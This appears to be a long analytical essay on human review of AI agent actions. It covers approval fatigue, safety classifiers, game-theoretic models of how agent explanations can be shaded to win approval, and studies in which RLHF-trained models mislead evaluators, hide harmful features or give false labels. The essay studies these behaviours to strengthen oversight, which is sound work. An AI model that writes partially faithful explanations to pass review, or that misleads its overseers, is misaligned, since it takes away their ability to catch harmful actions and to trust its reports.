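The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, which reviews actions in the product's "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on.

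The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Having the testers review what the classifier allowed would have raised the total catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic doesn't report what explanation accompanied the dangerous command. The testers may have seen the usual one-line description. If it described the dangerous command accurately, they ignored a warning, but if it described the harmless command that the researchers had replaced, it may have falsely reassured them. No group saw commands without descriptions, so the 13.6% measures attention to prompts as a whole, and we can't tell how much of the failure was due to trust in an explanation.

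The classifier probably didn't rely on any such description. Anthropic said that an earlier version was given the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own account of them. Including the agent's messages and tool output had made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. That version missed 17% of 52 real cases of this kind, which suggests that the 89% is partly due to how blatant the planted commands were.

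Anthropic published the test to justify making auto mode the default, and the design favored the classifier in several ways. The testers had no project to protect, so approving a bad command had little consequence for them. Every command in the test was dangerous, so the classifier couldn't be penalized for false alarms, though its earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual.

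The company's data from real use show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An independent experiment found people much more alert than Anthropic's testers were. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Those who approved actions one at a time stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions, letting through 96 of 238. They had good reason to keep checking, because more than a third of the actions were objectionable. Anthropic's testers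 saw one bad command in a long run of harmless ones, which is closer to everyday coding.

If testers performed equally well on all harmful actions and raised no false alarms, their review would earn 0.56 per action in the routine queue, before subtracting its cost. Approving everything would earn only 0.06 less, so even a review this quick would be worth doing only if it cost less than that difference.

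### Fatigue, or learning that prompts are safe

Approval fatigue is Anthropic's term for people having to click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The fall from 17% to 5% fits that description. It might also reflect differences between testers, since Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

Some loss of attention could even be reasonable. Suppose an overseer's 5% estimate for the routine queue rests on one harmful action in the last twenty. After ten more safe actions, the estimate falls to one in thirty, the point at which inspection at a cost of 0.3 stops being worthwhile. After fifty, it is one in seventy. A lower estimate can justify skipping a full investigation, but it hardly justifies failing to read an obviously dangerous command. If reading the command costs 0.03, it remains worthwhile until the chance of harm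 drops below one in three hundred.

A record of past approvals is poor evidence of what the overseer wants. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns from such records, because repeated approval may reflect habit or deadline pressure.

People treat larger decisions differently. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but 3% of individual permission requests. These figures can't be used to compare how often users catch harm, because a user may reject a safe plan in favor of another approach. But the difference fits the cost-benefit account, since plans arrive less often than commands and users can compare them with what they asked for without looking anything up.

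An agent's plan explains what it will do later, and users who approve the plan may not check the commands that follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. A user might want unused branches removed and approve a plan to do that, but the command that carries it out could delete shared branches that are still in use.

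### Attention as a limited supply

If each review uses up attention, sending more actions to a person could make oversight worse. Turan (2026) simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A guard program scores 125 proposed actions for risk, lets the low-scoring ones through and sends the rest to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, it reaches 20% at the 65th review.

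| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, the reviewer does better by seeing fewer actions. Turan points out that this follows from the assumed decline in reliability, so the simulation shows the consequences of fatigue but not how fast real reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on.

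Turan also reports moderate agreement about which of the 125 actions were risky, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement). The three reviewers were a language model playing cautious, pragmatic and strict roles. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Whether people would disagree as much is unknown. If they did, even a thorough inspection would not always settle whether an action was harmful, although the running example assumes that it does.

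An explanation that replaces some checks can be useful when attention is scarce. If explanations disclose harm half the time, the chance of harm after a clean explanation is 2.6% in the routine queue, below the 3.3% threshold for inspection, and 11% in the risky queue, well above it. An overseer who knows the disclosure rate should therefore approve actions with clean explanations in the routine queue and use the time saved to inspect those in the risky queue. An overseer who takes explanations at face value stops inspecting such actions in both queues.

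Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better explanations alone will keep people checking, because reading them critically takes the same attention and skill that long use of automation weakens. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that operators of a reliable automated system lose the practice they need to handle its failures. Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from other kinds of work. But even a modest loss of skill could change the decision in the routine queue. If inspecting an action takes an out-of-practice overseer effort worth 0.5 instead of 0.3, inspecting everything yields 0.45, less than the 0.50 from approving everything.

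## When explanations are shaped to win approval

An overseer who approves without checking relies on the disclosure rate, which the calculations so far have treated as fixed. But the rate depends on how the explanations are produced. The party that influences this, called the sender here, could be a developer, a training process or the agent itself, and it may favor approval over the overseer's payoff. Suppose the sender gains 1 from every approval, whether the action is safe or harmful, and nothing from a block.

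### The sender's best policy

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analyzed this kind of problem in a 2011 paper, *Bayesian Persuasion*. The sender commits to a policy for what to reveal in each state before learning the true state. The receiver knows the policy and updates by Bayes' rule. In their example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, but a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate can get 60% of all defendants convicted.

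In the risky queue, the overseer blocks by default, so a sender who discloses nothing gets no approvals. Full disclosure gets 80% of actions approved, but the sender can get more approved by giving some harmful actions clean explanations. The overseer keeps approving actions with clean explanations as long as the disclosure rate is at least the break-even rate of 5/9, so the sender's best policy is to disclose at exactly that rate.

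Of 90 actions from this queue, 72 are safe and 18 are harmful. The sender flags 10 of the harmful ones and gives clean explanations for the other 8. The overseer sees 80 clean explanations, of which 8 (exactly 10%) belong to harmful actions, and approves all 80, or 88.9% of the queue. The overseer gains 72 from the safe actions and loses 8 × 9 = 72 from the harmful ones, for a net gain of zero.

No other policy gets more approvals. The overseer's beliefs must average out to the prior of 20%. If the overseer approves a share *a* of actions, the chance of harm is at most 10% for those and at most 100% for the rest, so

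0.2 ≤ 0.1*a* + (1 − *a*),

which means that *a* is at most 8/9.

Compared with full disclosure, the approval rate rises by 8.9 percentage points, with all the extra approvals going to harmful actions, and the overseer loses 0.80 per action. The overseer interprets every explanation correctly but still does no better than by blocking every action. The sender prefers partially faithful explanations to both fully faithful and empty ones.

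The sender must disclose more when the stakes are higher. If a harmful action causes a loss of 99 instead of 9, the sender's best policy is to disclose 96% of harmful actions. In the routine queue, where the loss is 9, the overseer approves by default, so the sender discloses nothing and gets every action approved.

Being able to inspect helps the overseer more. If each inspection lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.3, the overseer approves an action without inspecting it only when the chance of harm is at most 3.3%. The sender's best policy in the risky queue is then to disclose 86% of harmful actions, which gives the overseer a payoff of 0.55 per action. The overseer never inspects under that policy but has to be willing to, because a sender that learns the overseer is no longer willing can go back to disclosing 56%.

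### Senders who know how the overseer reads

A reader who takes explanations at face value approves every action with a clean explanation, so the sender can stop disclosing altogether. Smaller errors by the reader also change the sender's best policy. The table shows these changes for the risky queue without inspections.

| Overseer's estimate of the disclosure rate | Sender's best disclosure rate | Share approved | Overseer's payoff |
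|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% (face-value reader) | 0% | 100% | −1.00 |
| 20 points too high | 35.6% | 92.9% | −0.36 |
| Correct | 55.6% | 88.9% | 0 |
| 20 points too low | 75.6% | 84.9% | +0.36 |

When the disclosure rate was fixed, over-trust did harm only if the break-even rate lay between the true rate and the overseer's estimate. A sender who knows the overseer's error can always choose a disclosure rate that meets this condition. Distrust now has an advantage, because the sender must disclose more to win approval from an overseer who underestimates the rate. This advantage disappears if the estimate is more than 44 points too low, because even full disclosure won't win approval.

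The adversary in von Beringe and Whitmeyer's model designs the decision rather than the explanation, but it can also exploit anyone who overreacts to even one reading. It cannot exploit someone who only underreacts. They note that, with two states and two readings, a person with the wrong prior always overreacts to one of the readings. An overseer who mistakes the risky queue for the routine one has the wrong prior, and so overreacts to one of the readings even when the explanations are clean.

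Their result also holds for the sender's problem, except that the fixed payoffs limit the loss to 1.00 per action. In the risky queue, no policy can reduce an underreactor's payoff below 0. An overreactor's estimate is already below 10% at the break-even disclosure rate, so the sender can disclose a little less and still win approval.

### Commitment and cheap talk

The sender's best policy flags ten of the 18 harmful actions. In each of those ten cases, the sender would do better at that moment to write a clean explanation instead. Bayesian persuasion assumes that the sender can't make this switch.

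Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't themselves affect the sender's payoff and that the sender can't commit to in advance. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's can still convey rough information, but it becomes less precise as their interests diverge. Here the sender wants approval whatever the state. If clean explanations won approval, the sender would attach one to every action, so the explanations would carry no information. A Bayesian overseer of the risky queue would therefore block everything. The overseer's payoff is 0 whether or not the sender can commit, but without commitment the sender's approval rate falls from 88.9% to 0%.

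A trained model is closer to the sender who commits. Training sets the weights before any request arrives, so the model's tendency to flag harmful actions is a fairly stable policy that an overseer could estimate from past cases. Training for approval also adjusts that tendency according to how much approval it earns on average, not separately for each request.

A model that predicts what the reader will do with its words and writes accordingly is better described as engaging in cheap talk. Claude Mythos Preview did something like this when its expectations about how developers would use the true label led it to return one it had identified as false.

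However, the receiver in Kamenica and Gentzkow's account of Bayesian persuasion knows the sender's policy, an assumption that often fails for trained models. An overseer rarely knows the disclosure rate, and a developer can change it with the next update. The overseer may then keep trusting explanations as if the old rate still applied. In that case, the outcome moves away from the sender's best policy against a well-informed overseer and towards its best policy against a reader who takes explanations at face value.

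### How training can lower disclosure without intent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings.

Suppose an agent writes two explanations for the same harmful deletion. In one it admits that it checked only the branch names, and in the other it says "these branches are no longer needed". Raters who can't see who uses the branches may well prefer the second. Training on their preferences then makes explanations like the second more common, and the disclosure rate falls. This can happen without anyone asking for deception, and without the model planning to deceive or representing the overseer at all. A product team could have the same effect by testing several wordings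 of a prompt and keeping the one users approve most often.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports a related change after preference training that included no instruction to deceive. Among answers that counted as deceptive both before and after training, the share that made a strongly committed claim rose from 5% to 40% on one test set and from 8% to 37% on another. The models' reported beliefs hardly changed. Anwar and colleagues say that training against automated monitors can also weaken the connection between a model's reasoning and its behavior.

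But training towards a sender's interests doesn't always make deception much more common. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), agents deceived customers in 21% of cases before training and in 23% to 25% after training that favored the business. The training was light, and the paper warns that other kinds of training could have a larger effect.

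### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In the best-known experiment on this with human readers, now over two years old, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on two tasks (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In the first, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

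Wen and colleagues used automatic stand-ins for human approval during training. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they gave rewards for passing the two simplest tests.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
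|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more likely to be correct after training. When the trained models answered questions wrongly, they supported their answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs but still made more mistakes.

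In the programming task, evaluators caught 70% of wrong outputs before training and 52% afterwards. For an overseer of the risky queue who never blocked a safe action, that drop would push the catch rate below break-even and reduce the payoff from 0.27 to −0.06.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them to 482 for training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model's answer was the same letter about 98% of the time.

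Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward version with a newer model, written reasoning and the full passages. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy dropped to little better than guessing, though it still didn't fall during training as it had in the original setup. They reran only this version and did not repeat the human study. For the programs, they found that training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't test how much this mattered. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

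Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it.

The critique is convincing about well-run training, where a model can get more reward by being right. The original figures therefore probably exaggerate how much ordinary RLHF trains models to mislead people. But the faulty setup resembles some approval prompts. A rater who reads "Delete old branches that nobody needs" and has no record of who uses them can only reward how the sentence sounds. Wen and colleagues' own results fit this interpretation, since models they trained on true correctness improved at the task and misled evaluators far less often.

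### A shopping assistant trained for satisfaction

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring a disclosure rate before and after training in *RLHS*, where they trained small language models as shopping assistants. A customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and had to rely on the assistant to find out which products had it. A larger language model played the customer and provided the reward by judging the conversation before learning whether the purchase met the need.

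A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared the information one assistant had about the cheapest product with its statements to the customer.

| What the assistant's information showed | Said the feature was there, before and after | Said it was missing, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5%, 97.8% | 3.7%, 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9%, 84.5% | 16.8%, 5.8% |
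| Feature missing | 11.8%, 67.9% | 61.9%, 25.8% |

In the remaining cases, the assistant expressed uncertainty. After the training, what it told customers became less closely tied to its internal estimates, which the researchers read from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. The training doesn't seem to have confused the assistant about the facts. Liang and colleagues call this indifference to truth. An overseer could learn to reverse a systematic lie, but indifference leaves less information to recover.

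Suppose explanations this reliable accompanied actions in the risky queue, a missing feature stood for harm, and the overseer approved an action only when the assistant said yes. Before training, the overseer would approve 72% of actions and earn 0.49 per action. After training, an overseer following the same rule would approve 92% and lose 0.44 per action. An overseer who knew the new rates would ignore the explanations and block everything.

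People who used such an assistant didn't notice the problem at first. Liang and colleagues had 200 people use either this assistant or one trained on feedback that simulated customers gave after seeing how the purchase turned out. Right after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether the product met their requirement, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. They regretted 64% of their decisions with the first assistant and 23% with the second.

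The main weakness of this evidence is that the training feedback came from a simulated customer. Real raters might be harder to please with false claims, or they might punish an honest "no" just as much. The models are also small and old by current standards, so these changes may be larger or smaller in the agents people now oversee.

### What a deceptive explanation adds to a false label

Training matters to an overseer only if people believe the explanations it produces. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this with 589 people. Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early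 language model. To get deceptive explanations, the researchers had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is false because" for true statements.

| Effect on belief in headlines, in points on the scale | False headline | True headline |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Extra effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanation accounts for about 30% of the total shift in each case, and the bare label accounts for the rest. In an approval prompt, the proposal acts as the label, so even an overseer who sees no explanation may be inclined to approve it.

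The advantage of deceptive explanations over honest ones was 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, but Danry and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison. Honest explanations may also have had less room to change beliefs, because they more often supported what people already believed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that falsehood itself persuades. The extra effect of the explanations over the labels is better evidence, since both groups received wrong verdicts.

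People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected. Logically invalid explanations were less persuasive, so readers have some protection against clumsy ones. Training for approval would probably erode that protection, because it favors explanations whose flaws raters miss. The researchers filtered the explanations for quality but did not train the model to persuade, so their results may understate the effect that training for approval could have.

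### Why an earlier measurement stops holding

Suppose a developer tests an agent and correctly finds that its explanations disclose 80% of harmful actions. The overseer of the risky queue approves actions with clean explanations and earns 0.44 per action. The developer then trains the agent further on user approvals, and the disclosure rate drops to 50%. If the overseer still relies on the 80% figure, which describes the agent before this training, they now lose 0.10 per action.

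The approval rate would not reveal the problem. It rises from 84% to 90% because the overseer now approves harmful actions that used to come with a flag. A developer could easily conclude from this that the agent was proposing better actions. Satisfaction ratings may not reveal the problem either, as the shopping experiment showed.

Tools for detecting deliberate deception may not help. Wen and colleagues tested a method that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model. Because their training setup had problems, this result suggests only that the method may not transfer.

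To find out whether the rate has changed, someone has to compare explanations with true outcomes again, for the version of the agent now being overseen. Thirty known harmful actions would usually be enough to notice a fall from 80% to 50%, since the expected number of flags would drop from 24 to 15. Finding thirty by inspecting actions at random would take about 150 inspections in the risky queue and 600 in the routine one. The sample has to include actions with clean explanations, because any newly hidden harms would be among them.

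## Whether to show, withhold or change an explanation

An overseer who knows the disclosure rate and applies Bayes' rule is never better off without an explanation that takes no time to read, but one who takes explanations at face value might be. At a disclosure rate of 30%, withholding explanations would save the second overseer 0.46 per action in the risky queue. An organization that runs an approval step could therefore withhold explanations, measure the disclosure rate and tell overseers what it is, or change what people see and do at the approval prompt.

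### What an audit is worth

Suppose a new agent's explanations are equally likely to disclose 30% or 90% of harmful actions. The average, 60%, is above the break-even rate of 56%, so an overseer who acts on it approves actions with clean explanations. In the risky queue this earns 0.8 − 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.08 per action. If an audit establishes the rate first, the overseer blocks everything at 30%, earning 0, and follows the explanations at 90%, earning 0.62. That averages 0.31 per action, so the audit is worth 0.31 − 0.08 = 0.23 per action.

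Finding 30 harmful actions in this queue would take about 150 inspections. At 0.3 each, these would cost 45, which the audit recovers after about 200 actions. Thirty harmful actions are plenty to tell the two rates apart, since the auditor should expect about 9 flags at the lower rate and 27 at the higher one.

The audit is worth much less if the overseer can also inspect actions at the prompt. They would then inspect actions with clean explanations unless they knew the rate was 90%, and that knowledge would add only about 0.03 per action. In the routine queue, without inspections, the audit is worth nothing because the overseer should follow the explanations at either rate.

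A reader who takes the risky queue's explanations at face value also averages 0.08 before the audit, and would gain the same 0.23 by acting on the audit's result. If the reader wouldn't act on it, the organization can, by withholding the explanations when the rate turns out to be 30%.

### Whether people use the rate when told

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether telling people how reliable an AI is changes how they use it. In their first experiment, 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI labeled 60 samples and got 10 wrong, all with 40% dark cells and 60% light. Beforehand, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither.

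Students who read "20% wrong" made fewer mistakes on the mislabeled samples than students who read neither "20% wrong" nor "80% correct", but the difference was significant only in the second of two blocks of trials with the AI. Students who read "80% correct" did not differ significantly from either group.

After the task, the uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average, closer to the true 17% than the estimates of the two informed groups (27% and 35%). Yet they had followed its wrong labels more and more as the task went on. People can't tell from an average error rate which cases to doubt, and here the errors were all of one kind.

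In a later experiment by Vicente and Matute, a general warning about AI errors helped somewhat, but people who had the warning and the AI still made more mistakes than people working without the AI. So telling overseers the disclosure rate would probably recover only part of the audit's value. "This agent's descriptions miss seven in ten harmful deletions" may work better than "they disclose three in ten", and it names the kind of action to worry about. These experiments concerned wrong labels, though, and no participant read an explanation.

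### Showing explanations selectively

Khanna and colleagues use their results from medical students to argue for selective explanations. They report that explaining all advice achieves 52% of the best attainable gain, explaining it only when the AI's confidence is high achieves 70%, and explaining it only to students whose first answers were less accurate than the median achieves 75%.

The paper calculates those percentages by mistakenly applying the gain among those who get explanations to everyone. The confidence policy shows explanations in only 52% of cases, and the competence policy shows them to only half of the students, so the rest gain nothing. The table corrects for this, and its last two columns also change the weight given to a wrong answer caused by an explanation, relative to an extra right answer.

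| Policy | Published gain, in points | Gain averaged over everyone | If a caused error costs 3 times as much | If it costs 9 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain everything | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.6 | −7.3 |
| Explain when AI confidence is high | 4.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Explain to less accurate students | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Explain nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Explaining everything is therefore the best of these policies when the two kinds of answer count equally. The selective policies do better once a caused error counts about twice as much as a right answer. At the running example's ratio of nine to one, they do much less damage than explaining everything, but explaining nothing is better still.

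The paper also gives the wrong figure for the best attainable gain, 6.3 points. A policy with perfect foresight would explain only correct advice, gaining 6.3 points in 73% of cases, which averages 4.6 points across all cases. Explaining everything achieves about 71% of that average.

Khanna and colleagues convert these gains into money by assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. They report $1.82 billion a year for explaining everything and $2.59 billion for the competence policy. But a gain of 3.3 percentage points on 500 million diagnoses is 16.5 million fewer errors, which would be worth about $182 billion at $11,000 each. The published amounts are therefore a hundred times too small on the paper's own assumptions. Those assumptions are also rough, since they assign the same cost to every error, however serious.

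Even the corrected comparison probably overstates the benefit of the selective policies. Khanna and colleagues used the same students to find the differences between groups and to estimate the value of a policy based on them, so some of the apparent advantage could be due to chance. The 4.7-point gain also has a standard error of 2.1. The AI's confidence predicted its accuracy poorly, since accuracy was 74.4% above the threshold and 73.4% overall. The confidence policy looks good mainly because explanations did less harm above the threshold, and that estimate (2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.9) is imprecise too.

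### What withholding gives up

Ideally, a policy would withhold explanations exactly when the AI is wrong, but a system that could detect its own errors could correct its recommendations instead. Any real policy has to rely on a proxy such as confidence, which in this experiment hardly separated right advice from wrong.

Withholding explanations also removes their flags. In the routine queue, explanations that disclose half of all harmful actions are worth 0.225 each, even to a face-value reader. An organization could keep that value by showing flags and hiding clean explanations. If overseers then followed their default whenever no flag appeared, they would earn 0 in the risky queue and 0.50 + 0.45φ in the routine one, so they would never do worse than with no explanations. But an overseer who gets used to seeing flags may come to read their absence as proof of safety.

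Other people need explanations too. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that transparency helps with auditing, detecting bias and handling appeals. A rejected job applicant can hardly contest a decision without knowing what it was based on, and an auditor needs the explanations to measure how often they disclose harm.

These uses don't require the overseer to read the explanation before deciding. The agent could write it in advance, and the software could hide it until the overseer's answer is final. Chan (2025), in *Value of AI Explanations*, registered an experiment that varies when participants see an explanation. They predict whether a loan applicant repaid, and can bid for a one-line explanation of the AI's prediction. Some see it before making their final prediction and others only afterwards, when it can satisfy their curiosity but can't improve their answer.

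Chan's design also includes a case where participants would be worse off without the explanation. They learn privately that the applicant's two-year gap in employment was for a training program. The AI learned from data in which such gaps usually meant someone had lost a job. If the explanation names the gap as the main reason for predicting a default, participants have grounds to disregard the prediction. Similarly, a programmer who knows that a colleague on leave still needs a branch has grounds to disregard the agent's choice of branches when the agent writes that it chose them by age.

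### Correcting one wrong belief at a time

Correcting one of a person's mistaken beliefs can lead them to make worse decisions if another belief is still wrong. This happened to the earlier overseer who overestimated both the share of harmful actions (40% instead of 20%) and the disclosure rate (80% instead of 50%).

*Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners* (Kornemann, 2026) analyzes a general version of this problem. A receiver is given accurate information and understands it correctly, but also learns from other sources and may misread those. Each source repeatedly reports a weighted sum of the quantities the receiver wants to know, plus random noise. A matrix *M* contains the true weights, and a matrix *N* contains the weights the receiver believes are true.

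In one of Kornemann's examples, an investor is learning the returns on two assets. Suppose both return 4%. One source reports the first asset's return and another reports the average of the two, so both report 4%. The investor wrongly believes that both sources count the first asset's return double, and concludes that the first asset returns 2% and the second 4%.

An adviser then reports that the two returns sum to 8%, and the investor understands this correctly. The investor's estimates add up to only 6%, so at least one has to rise. Raising the first would conflict with both older sources. The best fit to all three reports, weighted equally, puts the first return at 1.9% and the second at 5.7%. The investor now has a better estimate of the sum but a worse estimate of each return.

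Write *f* for the true values, *f̃* for the receiver's estimates before the new information, and *x* for the new source's weights. If the receiver thinks all the sources are equally noisy and independent, the estimates change by *E*(*f* − *f̃*), where

*E* = (*N*ᵀ*N*)⁻¹*xx*ᵀ / (1 + *x*ᵀ(*N*ᵀ*N*)⁻¹*x*).

The true weights *M* affect how wrong the receiver is initially, but they don't appear in *E*, which determines how a correction to one estimate spreads to the others. Kornemann proves that when there are at least two unknown quantities, even someone who knows *M* completely can't choose information that is safe for every possible misperception. Someone who knows *N* can do this by choosing *x* to be an eigenvector of (*N*ᵀ*N*)⁻¹. Such an *x* is a mix of the quantities that the receiver learns about independently of everything else, so the correction doesn't spread.

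For this investor, one such mix gives the second asset about a tenth of the first asset's weight. Reporting it would improve the estimates, moving them to about 2.3% and 4.0%. When there is only one unknown quantity, a correction cannot affect any other estimate, so accurate information that the receiver understands is always safe.

Kornemann's model concerns long-run learning and measures how far beliefs are from the truth, so it doesn't formally cover a choice between approving and blocking. But the overseer with two errors has much the same problem. An organization that knew only the true figures, 20% and 50%, couldn't foresee that announcing the 20% alone would do harm. If it asked what the overseer believed, it would know to correct the disclosure rate first. The overseer would then correctly keep blocking, both before and after learning the true share of harmful actions.

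### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 online participants, who had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

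| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance without improving overall accuracy, so it must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Judging by the averages, their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. If forcing changed an overseer's approvals by the same amounts, it would be worth about 0.25 per action in the risky queue, where mistaken approvals are common and serious. In the routine queue it would be worth about 0.02, which a 30-second wait could easily outweigh. Even with forcing, people did much worse on cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

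Participants found the forcing versions more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. An organization that chose the prompt its users preferred could therefore pick the one that prevents the least harm.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites an experiment with partial solutions, which leave some of the work to the reader. These reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. Leaving out part of a solution makes people work harder but gives them less to check, so this result would be expected if people benefit from being able to check an answer,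 as they did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

The kind of question may also matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking how the result would change if a key step were different was less effective, although participants considered it more helpful. Asking both kinds of question didn't seem to improve results and may have made them worse.

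This result is promising for coding agents, whose users often review a plan before any commands run. A prompt could read, "What does this plan assume about who uses these branches?" But drafts of emails and reports are easier to judge than shell commands, so the result needs repeating with programmers.

An approval prompt could also include a second model's case for blocking the action. *Dissenting Explanations* reports an experiment in which people judged whether reviews were deceptive. Showing them a conflicting prediction with its own explanation reduced over-reliance without lowering overall accuracy. The second model's argument might be just as unfaithful as the agent's, but it would give the overseer a specific objection to check.

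### Evidence beside the explanation

Explanations can also distract people from the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people use an AI fact-checker on eight claims each. For each claim, they saw a verdict of true or false and the AI's certainty, and could open two documents the AI had used. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. A third also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

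| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. But people were much less likely to open all the evidence when they had an explanation. Across the three groups, people said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanation in 51.8%. People who trusted the AI more tended to use explanations more and evidence less.

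Reading less of the evidence did not measurably hurt participants' performance in this study. But half of the verdicts were wrong, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, and the documents behind the explanations were one click away. Some participants said they caught errors by comparing the explanations with the documents. An overseer who skips the evidence can't notice when an explanation misdescribes a command. The study can't show how much the evidence helped, because every group had it.

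Convenience seems to have mattered. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to sources outside the page. For the branch deletion, this suggests putting each branch's owner and last change in the prompt, so the overseer can see them without searching. If software took these facts from the project's records, the agent would also have less opportunity to describe them misleadingly.

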